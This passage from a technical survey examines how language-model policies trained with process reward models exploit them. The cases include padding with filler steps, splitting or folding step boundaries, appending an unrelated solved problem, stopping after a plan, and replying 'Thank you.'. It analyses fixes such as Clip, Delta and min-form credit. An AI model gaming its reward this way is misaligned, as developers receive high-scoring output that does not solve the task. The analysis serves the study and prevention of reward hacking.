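They also suggest generative PRMs, which write an assessment before giving a score, but did not test one. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since their scorer was a capable language model that compared whole critiques and the policy still exploited it.

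The single-sentence answers that Tiwari and colleagues obtained by training on a different PRM fit the same explanation.

### Why a PRM that picks good answers can still fail in training

PRMs became known for choosing among finished answers, which they do well. Cheng and colleagues had their PRM pick the best of 1,024 answers per problem written by Deepseek-7B, an open model. This raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%. The same PRM led to the "Thank you." answers.

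In selection, the candidates come from a model that wasn't trained against the PRM. They are much like the solutions in the PRM's training data, and the PRM only has to tell better attempts from worse ones. Training against the PRM changes the candidates. An answer that would appear once in a million samples can become the usual one if the policy ever samples it or reaches it by small steps. A PRM's average accuracy on ordinary solutions gives little information about how it scores emoji, copied paragraphs and birthday greetings.

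Wang and colleagues measured this drift. They trained a small model to predict the process reward, froze it, and compared its judgements with the critique-matching score as training went on. Its accuracy declined steadily, while a second copy that they kept retraining on the policy's latest critiques remained accurate. Such retraining needs reliable labels for the new text, which here came from human critiques. Gao and colleagues' automatic labelling would not provide reliable labels for padding, since it tends to mark empty steps as correct.

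## How step boundaries are split and merged for reward

A PRM scores steps, but the policy writes the marks that separate them. Cheng and colleagues split answers at double line breaks. In *RL Tango* (2025), the policy puts each step between a pair of tags, a format it learns beforehand by imitating worked solutions to 113,000 math problems. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that turns an answer into a list of text segments, each paired with its reward, so the division into steps is part of the reward. If the policy controls that division, it can change any reward that depends on the number of steps by adding or removing a few marks in the same reasoning, without the extra text that padding needs.

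### Two rewards that depend on the count

*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), whose later version calls the method ScalePRM, gives the fullest record of such exploits. The aim was to train a policy without reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each of about 64,000 solutions sixteen times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. From these labels, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to give a reason for its judgement of each step, mark the step correct or incorrect, and end with a verdict on the whole answer. This model then supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with sixteen answers to each.

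Their simplest reward is the verdict alone, $y$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The step-augmented reward mixes the verdict with the share of steps that the PRM marks correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The global step reward, which comes from RL Tango, pays each of an answer's $K$ steps

$$r_k = \frac{c_k}{K}$$

where $c_k$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. This is length normalisation with verdicts in place of scores.

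The table applies both formulas to one wrong answer, with the verdict at "no" throughout. Only the cuts change.

| How the text is cut | Share correct | Step-augmented reward | Sum of $c_k/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one of them wrong | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The four correct steps cut into twenty | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| One step, marked correct | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| One step, marked incorrect | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

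### Appending a solved problem

Rahman and colleagues found an exploit that works without step rewards because it moves the boundary of the whole answer. The policy attempted the given problem, then added a different problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the added problem and gave full marks. In one sample, the right answer was 204, but the policy went on to multiply the matrix (−1 10) by −1/2, twice over, and received a reward of 1.0. With the two reward models that judge steps, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. With a third model, which gives only a verdict, the same thing happened at about training step 400.

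Their fix is a format check that sets the reward to zero unless the answer has exactly one pair of answer tags, exactly one boxed result, and no text after the answer. With the check in place, the policy trained on the verdict reward averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained on a verified outcome reward. Random rewards left accuracy flat, so the gain did not come from the training procedure alone. Training with another reward without reference answers, given for agreeing with the majority of sixteen sampled solutions, collapsed after 150 steps. By then the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

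The format check settles where the answer ends. It places no limit on the number of steps inside.

### Cutting simple operations into many steps

The training reward and the average number of steps rose together under the step-augmented reward. Rahman and colleagues print two solutions to the same problem, which asks for the sum of the bases $b$ above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the policy solved it in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps, including nine for a conversion to base 10 that had earlier taken two. Both solutions reach the correct sum, 70.

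If the PRM marked every step of both solutions correct, the extra cuts didn't raise the reward there, because 39 out of 39 is the same share as 19 out of 19. The policy must have been rewarded for the habit on answers with marked errors, where an extra correct step raises the average. It doesn't have to know where its error is to gain from this. If it cuts every step of the five-step answer in two and the error falls in one of the halves, the share of correct steps rises from 4/5 to 9/10.

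Under this formula, a rejected answer can earn at most 0.4 and an accepted one earns at least 0.6, so re-cutting the steps can't lift a rejected answer above an accepted one. It does decide the order among answers with the same verdict. GRPO's standardisation magnifies even a small gap, such as the one between 0.38 and 0.32, and hard problems produce many groups in which every answer is rejected. The step-augmented reward gave the worst accuracy of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues compared.

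Splitting also undermined Selective Advantage, a reward that does not average over steps. It starts from the advantage that the verdict gives the whole answer, then sets it to zero on correct steps if it is negative and on incorrect steps if it is positive. Without a further penalty, the number of steps kept growing throughout training. Rahman and colleagues explain that their PRM is unreliable on long solutions and marks few steps wrong, so the selection no longer separates good steps from bad ones. The formula also implies that if the PRM misses the errors in a long wrong answer, nearly all of its steps count as correct, their negative advantages are set to zero, and the update hardly discourages the answer.

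Rahman and colleagues name step penalties as the remedy but give no formula or size for them. As with the length penalty, the size is hard to choose. Adding one correct step to a five-step answer with two correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 2/5 to 3/6, which adds 0.04 to the step-augmented reward. A penalty of 0.04 per step cancels that gain, but it also subtracts 0.76 from the full reward of 1 for a sound 19-step solution, which gives the policy a strong incentive to merge its steps. Penalizing departures from the starting model's step count in either direction would avoid this, but it would also discourage longer solutions where a problem needs them.

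Selective Advantage averaged 44.0% over MATH-500 and two AIME sets, presumably with the penalty switched on, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 41.2% for the global step reward. The three-point lead is modest evidence that step information helped, since each AIME set has only thirty problems. The global step reward added almost nothing to the verdict.

### Folding a solution into one step

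With the global step reward and no penalty, the policy instead began to put whole solutions inside a single pair of tags after some initial training. Rahman and colleagues explain that one accepted step earns 1/1, while the credit for several steps is diluted. This explanation is incomplete, because five correct steps at 0.2 each also add up to 1.

Folding does raise the total for an answer with an error in it, from 0.60 to 1.00 in the table, if the PRM accepts the folded step. If the PRM rejects it, the total is −1, so folding raises the expected total only when the PRM accepts more than 80% of the time. Acceptance was very likely because the PRM read the single block as several implied steps and typically marked the first one correct, since mistakes rarely occur at the start of a solution. The training code still counted one step, so the verdict on that first implied step set the reward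 for the whole answer.

The method's advantage calculation adds a second incentive. It pools the step rewards from all answers in the group, subtracts their mean from each, divides by their standard deviation, and gives every token the sum of the results from its own step onward. Suppose the group has two fully correct answers, one with a single step and one with five. The pool holds one reward of 1 and five of 0.2, with a mean of 0.33. The one-step answer gets an advantage of about +2.24, and the first step of the five-step answer gets about −2.24, although neither contains an error. If every step in both answers is wrong, the signs reverse and the update favours the longer answer. Subtracting a mean at every step therefore brings back the bias that dividing by $K$ removed from the totals. This would also fit the timing, since the mean turns positive only once the policy gets most of its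 steps right.

*RL Tango* nevertheless reports good results with this reward. Its policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 37.0% for GRPO with the verified outcome reward alone. Training combined the step part with a verified outcome reward and reduced the step part's weight from 0.1 towards 0.001. Rahman and colleagues kept that weight at 0.2 and had no verified reward to counterbalance it.

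### A baseline that charges for every step

Cheng and colleagues ran into one-step answers by another route. Their min-form credit depends on the worst step, so the number of steps should not matter. The bias came from the baseline. In one version they took the average reward per step in the other answers to the same prompt and subtracted it at every step. Leaving out the verified reward and discounting, the advantage at step $t$ of answer $i$ is

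$$A_t = \sum_{j \ge t} \left(r_j - b\right), \qquad b = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m \ne i} \frac{R_m}{K_m}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of step $j$, $M$ is the number of answers in the group, and $R_m$ and $K_m$ are the total reward and the number of steps of answer $m$.

Suppose the other answers each earn a total of 0.6 over six steps, which makes $b$ 0.1. An answer that also earns 0.6 over six steps has an advantage of 0, and one that earns 0.6 in a single step has an advantage of 0.5. As one-step answers spread through the group, $b$ rises to 0.6, and the six-step answer's advantage falls to 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0. The penalty for extra steps therefore grows as the policy shifts toward one-step answers.

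This baseline biases the update because it depends on how many steps the policy has yet to write, not only on the text so far. The pooled mean in the global step reward has the same defect.

Since double line breaks marked the steps, the policy learned not to write them. In one sample, the task was to find the length of the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The answer sets up a coordinate system, finds a midpoint and applies the distance formula with only single line breaks in between, so the PRM scored all of it as one step. It concludes that the length is $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, but the correct length is 30.

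The baseline that avoided the problem works on tokens. It averages the returns over the token positions of the other answers and subtracts the result once from each token's return, however many steps follow. Cheng and colleagues divide by the maximum length of 8,192 tokens because dividing by each answer's own length would introduce a bias towards length. This makes the baseline weak. An answer whose worst step scores 0.6 and ends at token 400 adds only 0.6 × 400/8192, or about 0.03, to the baseline, so another answer with the same score still gets nearly its full return as an advantage.

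### Taking the boundaries away from the policy

A required format is the simplest control, and both tag-based methods start with it. The policy needs supervised training on the format first, because otherwise it would earn no reward under a strict check. The format sets how the policy marks a step but doesn't limit how much the policy puts in one. A stricter version would also compare the number of tags with the number of judgements the PRM returns and withhold the step reward when they differ, which would have caught the folded solutions. RL Tango applies a similar check to its reward model, which loses format reward if its step numbering doesn't match the policy's.

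Scoring fixed windows, for instance every 50 tokens, prevents the policy from choosing step boundaries. But the windows cut through the middle of equations, so the designer would have to train the PRM on fragments, and a verdict on half an equation means little. The policy can also still raise its share of correct windows by padding. A 400-token answer with one faulty window has a share of 7/8, and the same answer padded to 800 tokens has 15/16. Unlike re-cutting, padding uses up the token limit and can be seen in the length of the answers.

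Some methods split answers into steps at high-entropy tokens, where the model is least certain what comes next. If they measure entropy with the policy being trained, the boundaries move as the policy becomes more confident, even if it isn't exploiting the reward and its reasoning hasn't changed. A frozen reference model would give steadier boundaries. It requires one more pass over each answer, but training code that computes a KL penalty already makes that pass.

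A separate segmenter, a model that divides the finished answer into steps by content, would keep steps intact regardless of the policy's formatting. It requires another model call per answer, and the policy can still learn phrasing that the segmenter tends to split into many small steps, so the hand-editing test should cover the segmenter as well as the PRM.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) sets step boundaries using the evaluator's verdicts. For correct solutions, it merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought", which gets a single reward. For incorrect ones, it groups steps by whether they match the answer. If the evaluator marks the first four steps of a five-step answer correct and the last one wrong, the answer has two thoughts. If the policy then splits those four steps into twenty, the answer still has two thoughts. However, the step that solved the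 problem gets the same credit as the routine ones around it. Longer runs of correct steps are also more likely to be broken up by a mistaken verdict. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct 20-step solution has a 64% chance of being wrongly split at least once.

Adding up step scores can be unsafe even when the policy can't change the step boundaries. When a language model operates a website, the site determines what counts as a step, such as filling in a field. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes agents that earned a reward for each such step and kept filling in fields without ever submitting the form.

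## Capping and differencing step scores: Clip and Delta

To reduce the padding in their runs, Gao and colleagues used Clip and Delta, two rules that change the step scores before PPO uses them. Both rules leave the PRM unchanged and take only a few lines of code. A designer can also combine them by applying Clip first and then Delta.

### Clip

With $s_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$ and $\eta$ for a threshold, Clip gives each step the reward

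$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

In the hand-editing test, answer A was correct, with four steps at 0.9, and answer B was wrong, with steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, all of A's steps get 0, so A keeps its outcome reward of 5. B's steps get 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.1, a total of −0.6. Adding ten padding steps that score 0.8 doesn't change either answer's return, and neither does repeating or splitting a good step. Padding steps that score below 0.7 reduce the return. The closing fragments in Gao and colleagues' padded sample scored 0.20 or less, so Clip at this threshold would have subtracted at least 0.5 for each one.

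Removing steps can still raise a wrong answer's return. Deleting B's third step raises its return from −0.6 to −0.1, and replacing the whole answer with an opening remark raises it to 0, the most a wrong answer can get. If a failed attempt returns −0.6 and a successful one returns 5, trying has a higher expected return than giving up only when the chance of success exceeds about 11%. On harder problems, the policy gets more reward by not trying.

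Clip can also increase the incentive to plan without solving. In the nine-step answer from Cheng and colleagues, stopping after the three planning steps would have raised the total score by only 0.17. Their PRM gives both positive and negative scores, so 0 is a natural threshold. With Clip at that threshold, the full answer scores −1.77 and the plan alone scores 0, so the gain from stopping is about ten times as large. With an outcome reward of 5, the policy would need to succeed about 26% of the time for attempting a full solution to be worthwhile.

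### Choosing the threshold

Gao and colleagues do not report their threshold, but they aim to give most steps a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps a negative reward. Because rewards are capped at 0, padding cannot gain reward at any threshold. The threshold therefore determines how many errors are penalized and how much the reward for sound steps is lowered.

If the threshold is too low, Clip doesn't penalize bad steps. At 0.1, B gets 0 from the PRM, just as it would with the verified outcome reward alone, so running the PRM has no benefit. If the threshold is too high, Clip penalizes every step. At 0.95, a correct forty-step solution that scores 0.9 throughout loses 2 of its 5 points, while the same solution written as one step loses only 0.05. This would encourage the policy to write fewer, larger steps.

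One way to set the threshold is to score the steps in the starting policy's correct answers and pick a value that nine steps in ten exceed. If the remaining steps fall below it by 0.1 on average, a correct forty-step solution loses 0.4, or 8% of its outcome reward. The designer then checks how many of the faulty steps in wrong answers fall below the same value. If few do, no threshold will help much, because the PRM does not separate good steps from bad ones. The designer needs to repeat this check during training, because the scores shift as the policy's writing changes.

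The exact limits hardly mattered in one setting. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested six ranges for the step rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Accuracy varied between 52% and 58% with no clear trend, and the run without limits reached 58%. But the reward model in that method keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to give new exploits lower rewards. Limits probably matter more with a frozen PRM, which can't adapt this way.

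### Delta

For an answer with $K$ steps, Delta gives the rewards

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step's score drops out because, in Gao and colleagues' view, the outcome reward gives that step enough guidance. A's steps get 0, 0, 0.9 and 0, and B's get 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. B's second step gets the largest reward in that answer because an error follows it, which looks perverse. The policy learns from returns, though, and there the next step's score cancels. With $w$ for the weight of the outcome reward and $C$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the return from any step before the last is

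$$G_k = \sum_{i=k}^{K-2} (s_i - s_{i+1}) + s_{K-1} + w\,C = s_k + w\,C$$

Every score after $s_k$ is added once and subtracted once, so these scores cancel. Each step before the last gets credit for its own score plus the outcome, and the last step gets credit for the outcome alone.

The derivation assumes no discounting, which *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes as common practice for language models. With $\gamma$ below 1, later scores don't cancel completely, so a step loses a little credit when good steps follow it. The derivation also assumes that PPO's $\lambda$ is 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and steps of 50 tokens, a reward one step later has a weight of only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, and the critic's predictions have to supply the rest of the cancellation. Until the critic is accurate, a step can gain credit because the next one is bad.

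The table gives the return from each step of the two answers under the plain sum and under the new rules, with Clip's threshold set to 0.7.

| Rule | A, steps 1 to 4 | B, steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8.6, 7.7, 6.8, 5.9 | 2.6, 1.7, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Clip | 5, 5, 5, 5 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.1 |
| Delta | 5.9, 5.9, 5.9, 5 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, −0.5, 0 |

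Clip passes the penalty for B's third step back to the two sound steps before it. Delta confines the low credit to the third step, and combining the two methods leaves that step as the only one with a penalty. Singling out the third step requires an algorithm that computes a separate advantage for each step or token. Standard GRPO uses one total per answer, so Delta reduces to the first step's score plus the outcome reward, and the PRM's scores for later steps have no effect. Clip still works under standard GRPO because its total includes all the penalties.

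### Whether Delta removes the reason to continue

Delta passes the hand-editing test when judged by total return. A gets 5.9 and B gets 0.9 with or without padding, and none of the six edits raises either total. But PPO reinforces each choice according to the return from that point on, and by that measure Delta still gives the model an incentive to keep writing. The argument below follows from Delta's definition. Gao and colleagues did not test it or report the length of the answers in their Delta runs.

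Suppose the line break that ends a step counts as the step's last token, so the step's reward falls on it. After A's fourth step, the policy can write the end-of-answer marker or a line break that leads to a fifth step. If it stops, the fourth step is the last, and the marker's return is 5. If it goes on, the fourth step is no longer the last, and the line break's return is 5.9. The plain sum of scores gives the same push of 0.9 towards an extra step when that step scores 0.9. After a fifth step that scores 0.8, the policy has the same choice again, with a return of 5 for stopping and 5.8 for going on.

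Delta limits the incentive to continue. Under the plain sum, the return from continuing rises with every padding step, while under Delta it stays at 5.9 however many steps follow. But because this limited incentive recurs after every step, it may still lengthen the answers until the KL penalty or the token limit stops them. The incentive is weaker if the training code assigns the line break to the following step, because continuing then returns 5 if the new step is the last one and more only if another step follows.

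Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive. A score of 0.9 becomes 0, so stopping and continuing both return 5 after A's fourth step. The incentive reverses for steps below the threshold. After B's third step, which scores 0.2, stopping returns 0 and continuing returns −0.5 plus 5 times the chance of still reaching the right answer, so the policy gains by continuing only if that chance is above 10%.

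Another repair would be to give the last step its own score as well. Stopping and continuing would then both return 5.9 after A's fourth step, without any threshold. But an opening remark with no solution would earn its own score of 0.9, whereas Delta as defined gives it nothing.

### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

Delta resembles potential-based shaping in that both use differences of neighbouring scores that cancel in a sum, but they subtract in opposite directions. With the PRM's score as the potential and a final potential of zero, shaping rewards step $k$ with $s_k - s_{k-1}$, and the return from step $k$ is $w\,C - s_{k-1}$. The policy can't change $s_{k-1}$ during step $k$, so shaping adds nothing once the critic is accurate. Under Delta, the return is $w\,C + s_k$, which depends on what the policy writes in step $k$. This gives the policy new information, but the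 shaping theorem no longer guarantees that a policy that is optimal for the outcome reward stays optimal.

Delta's update is also not the gradient of the total return. The reward for step $k-1$ contains $-s_k$, so step $k$ affects a reward that the training code has already assigned to the step before it. Adding that reward to the return from step $k$ gives

$$r_{k-1} + G_k = s_{k-1} + w\,C$$

and $s_k$ has vanished. A method that followed the true gradient of the total would ignore the PRM's score of every step after the first, apart from encouraging the policy to write at least two steps. Delta teaches the policy about individual steps only because the usual return calculation leaves out the earlier reward. In effect, it trains each step on its own score and on the outcome, without any credit for the scores of later steps.

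The designer can still limit the damage. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome reward is 5, so a higher score at any single step can offset a drop of at most 20 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. Replacing a risky calculation that scores 0.6 with a vague remark that scores 0.95 increases the expected reward if it lowers that chance by less than 7 points. Applying Clip first, with a threshold of 0.7, reduces the gain in score from 0.35 to 0.1, which offsets a drop of only 2 points.

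### Results in training

Gao and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs and testing it on MATH. Every run in the table included the verified outcome reward.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

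All three versions avoided the collapse that had taken greedy accuracy to 11.16% with the plain sum, but they improved little on the verified outcome reward. In greedy accuracy, Clip alone was slightly below that baseline, Delta was almost level with it, and the combination was 0.86 points above it. Sampled results improved by 0.9 to 1.4 points, with Clip alone doing best.

Gao and colleagues then used the combination on five more models. They do not report Clip or Delta separately for these.

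| Model (all Instruct versions) | Greedy, outcome only (%) | Greedy, with Clip and Delta (%) | Sampled, outcome only (%) | Sampled, with Clip and Delta (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
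| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

On average, the step rewards added 0.4 points to greedy accuracy and 1.2 points to sampled accuracy. Gao and colleagues call a drop in greedy accuracy on Qwen2-Math-7B the only exception to a consistent improvement, but their tables contain others. For Qwen2-7B, the chance that at least one of sixteen sampled answers is right fell from 83.40% to 83.22%, and greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.72% to 87.64%.

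Differences of this size are hard to tell from chance. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 0.65 points. Gao and colleagues also report only one result per reward, with no spread over repeated runs. When they trained Qwen2-7B on the verified outcome reward alone, raising the number of questions per batch from 1,024 to 4,096 added 1.08 points of greedy accuracy, more than twice what Clip and Delta added to that model. The gain in sampled accuracy is more convincing because it appeared on all six models.

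The extra accuracy also takes more computing time. *PRPO* (2026), which combines step and outcome rewards differently, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took 46.8 seconds per training step without a PRM and 80.8 seconds with one. Clip and Delta also need PRM scoring. For tasks with checkable answers, a designer might gain as much accuracy by using that time for a larger batch.

### Replications, objections and variants

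Other groups have reproduced the failure, but no one seems to have independently replicated the Clip and Delta results yet. Cheng and colleagues found that summed PRM scores made a 7-billion-parameter policy collapse at training step 25, even when some problems also had a verified reward. They did not try Clip or Delta in their main experiments, and neither did Zhang and colleagues when they compared step rewards on a model of the same size.

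The two rules have not become standard. *PRPO* describes adding the average step score to the outcome reward as common practice, although averaging failed the hand-editing test. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) still trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO on the plain sum of PRM probabilities over all steps, together with a reward for the final answer.

*VeriGate* (2026) argues against the kind of credit that Delta gives, because a step that looks good in isolation can lead nowhere and an uncertain step can lead to a solution. It instead gives each step the sum of the scores that follow, so the continuation also counts as evidence about the step. How much this matters depends on what the PRM measures. If the score estimates whether the problem is still solvable, as Gao and colleagues' automatic labels roughly do, it already reflects where the step leads.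 If it only measures whether the step is valid, Delta discards information in the later scores, and the outcome reward has to make up for the loss. Summing the later scores brings back the reward for extra steps, so such a method needs another way to prevent padding.

Both rules limit what the learned reward can add, and results from training on whole-answer scores also support such a limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) put different ceilings on these scores in PPO and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. The shape of the limit also mattered, as a curve that rose slowly and then flattened abruptly led to reward hacking later in training. Clip also flattens abruptly at its threshold, so a smoother cap may be worth trying, though nobody seems to have tested one on step scores.

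Capping step scores does not prevent every exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained on PRM scores alone learned to give empty or nonsensical answers. Training the PRM on step labels from the paper's own unsupervised model eliminated these answers, but the policy then put its full solution into a single long step. Clip would not discourage empty answers, which have no steps to penalise, or single-step answers, which incur no penalty if the step is accepted. Delta gives a one-step answer no step reward, which discourages putting the whole solution into one step as long as the first of several steps would have scored above zero.

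Clip keeps only the penalties, and an experiment with agents suggests that this can leave a policy with too little to learn from. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used capped, potential-based step rewards for simulated shopping and household tasks. Agents that received only the positive rewards collected 8.6 of them per episode in the first half of training and 17.3 in the second, while their success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Agents that received only the penalties had a success rate that stayed near 3%. The paper concludes that a reward should include both positive and negative values, though it does not claim that this prevents exploitation. Gao and colleagues' policies started from much higher success rates, so they could learn more from the outcome reward than these agents could.

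The opposite design keeps only bonuses and limits them to correct answers. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly each correct answer and an expert's solution would change the model's output layer. It then subtracts the average similarity of the correct answers in the group and replaces any negative result with 0. A correct answer therefore never gets less than it would from the outcome reward alone, whereas under Clip a correct answer with one step at 0.2 gets 4.5 instead of 5. This guarantee covers the reward but not the advantage. If all four answers in a GRPO group are correct and only one gets a bonus, the other three have negative advantages after standardising, so the update discourages them.

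Clip also gives an extra step a reward of 0 whether the step is productive or empty. *Cliff* (2026) addresses this problem for a reward based on the part of an answer before its first mistake. It derives two conditions that together rule out exploitation by length: a correct answer must always outrank a wrong one, and a wrong answer must not gain by extending its valid part. The first condition holds if a token in the valid part of a wrong answer earns less than about 0.3 of what a token in a correct answer earns. The second requires a fraction so close to zero that the main experiments use zero. But *Cliff* argues that the second condition is stricter than necessary, because extending the valid part is only exploitation if the added text is padding or repetition. Limiting the reward does not separate padding from useful reasoning, so the model that scores the steps has to do that.

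## Scoring an answer by its worst step

Clip and Delta limit how much an extra step can add to a sum of scores. Cheng and colleagues' method PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning) is built on min-form credit, which replaces the sum with the lowest step score. Developers already ranked finished answers by their lowest-scored step because one wrong step usually spoils a solution, and PURE applies the same rule in training.

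### How min-form credit works

Let $s_k$ be the PRM's score of step $k$, $K$ the number of steps and $w$ the position of the lowest score. The return from step $k$ is

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \min(s_k, \dots, s_K) & k \le w \\ 0 & k > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, because each of them led the policy there. Later steps get zero because they cannot change the minimum. Answer B from the hand-editing test, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, has returns of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

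PURE produces these returns without changing the code that adds up rewards. It multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_k = \frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_k$$

The weights in an answer add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the lowest scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{-s_w/T}$ turns the weight into

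$$\frac{e^{-(s_k - s_w)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-(s_j - s_w)/T}}$$

For every step except the worst, $s_k - s_w$ is positive, so its exponential shrinks to zero as $T$ approaches zero. The exponential of the worst step is always 1. In the limit, the worst step's reward is its own score and every other step's reward is zero, so the sum of rewards from any step onwards equals the return above. If two steps tie for the lowest score, they split the weight and the answer's total stays the same.

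Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. This gives B's steps weights of 0.001, 0.001, 0.980 and 0.018, and B's total is about 0.21, against a minimum of 0.20. At a temperature of 1 the total is 0.56, not far below B's plain average of 0.65. The formula divides scores by the temperature, so a PRM whose scores cover a wider or narrower range needs a different temperature.

Their comparison of temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B gives average accuracies of 42.8% at 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1. This is weak evidence because the runs supposedly included some verified answers, but the figures for 0.1 match the main results for step scores alone on all five benchmarks, so one set is probably mislabelled.

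The sign of the scores matters too. PURE's PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, so the steps up to and including an error get a negative return. With a PRM that scores from 0 to 1, B's faulty third step has a return of +0.2. That is above PURE's baseline of a few hundredths, so the update would make the error more likely. Subtracting a threshold such as 0.7 from every score first would turn that return into −0.5.

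### What the minimum blocks and what it rewards

The table applies min-form credit to the two answers from the hand-editing test, with 5 added for a correct final answer.

| Edit | A, exact minimum | B, exact minimum | B, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Append ten padding steps | 5.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Repeat or split the first step | 5.9 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Merge the last two steps | 5.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
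| Delete the third step | 5.9 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Stop after the second step | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Answer nothing | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Padding cannot raise the minimum step score, and neither can repeating a step or splitting a sound one. With a soft minimum at a temperature of 0.1, padding still has a small effect, because each extra step takes a little weight away from the faulty one. A hundred padding steps would raise B's score from 0.21 to 0.32, and about 400 would together weigh as much as the faulty step.

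Removing text raises the return far more. Deleting B's third step triples its return, and stopping after the second step raises it from 0.2 to 0.9. For the nine-step answer that planned in its first three steps and then made mistakes, the exact minimum gives −0.70 to the full answer and 0.75 to the plan alone. Stopping after the plan therefore gains 1.45, compared with 0.17 under the plain sum.

Cheng and colleagues use the same answer to argue that min-form credit keeps a model from planning without solving. They are right about the update from that one sample, because every step in it has a negative return and so becomes less likely, including the planning. But a policy samples many answers, and one that stops after the plan will score higher than an honest attempt containing an error.

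The empty answers and the "Thank you." responses that took over at step 270 are the extreme case. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a related failure from rerunning the PURE code with its own reward models. After about 100 training steps, one policy had learned to begin a correct derivation and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote down the two cases to solve, then stopped, and scored 0.99. With a different PRM, policies ended up writing little more than a line break, which scored about 0.65, higher than a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.6.

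Taking the minimum also penalises longer solutions if the PRM sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it gives a correct step a low score 5% of the time, independently of the other steps. A correct ten-step solution then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such score, and a correct forty-step solution has an 87% chance.

### The training runs

Cheng and colleagues built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained three policies (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight answers per problem in each round. Each policy learned from verified answers alone, step scores alone, or step scores on every problem plus verified answers on a random tenth of the problems. A verified answer earned a reward of 1.

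The runs with summed credit that collapsed at step 25 used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By step 80 their average accuracy over five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Training with min-form credit and the same PRM remained stable for more than 200 steps.

The table shows average accuracy (%) on the five benchmarks under min-form credit. The last two columns show the combined reward's lead over verified answers alone, in percentage points, with and without AMC23, a set of problems from an American high school competition.

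| Policy | Verified only | Step scores only | Both | Lead | Lead without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The average of 49.3 printed for step scores alone does not match the five scores beside it, which average 48.3, the same as for verified answers alone. Either the average or one of the five scores is a misprint.

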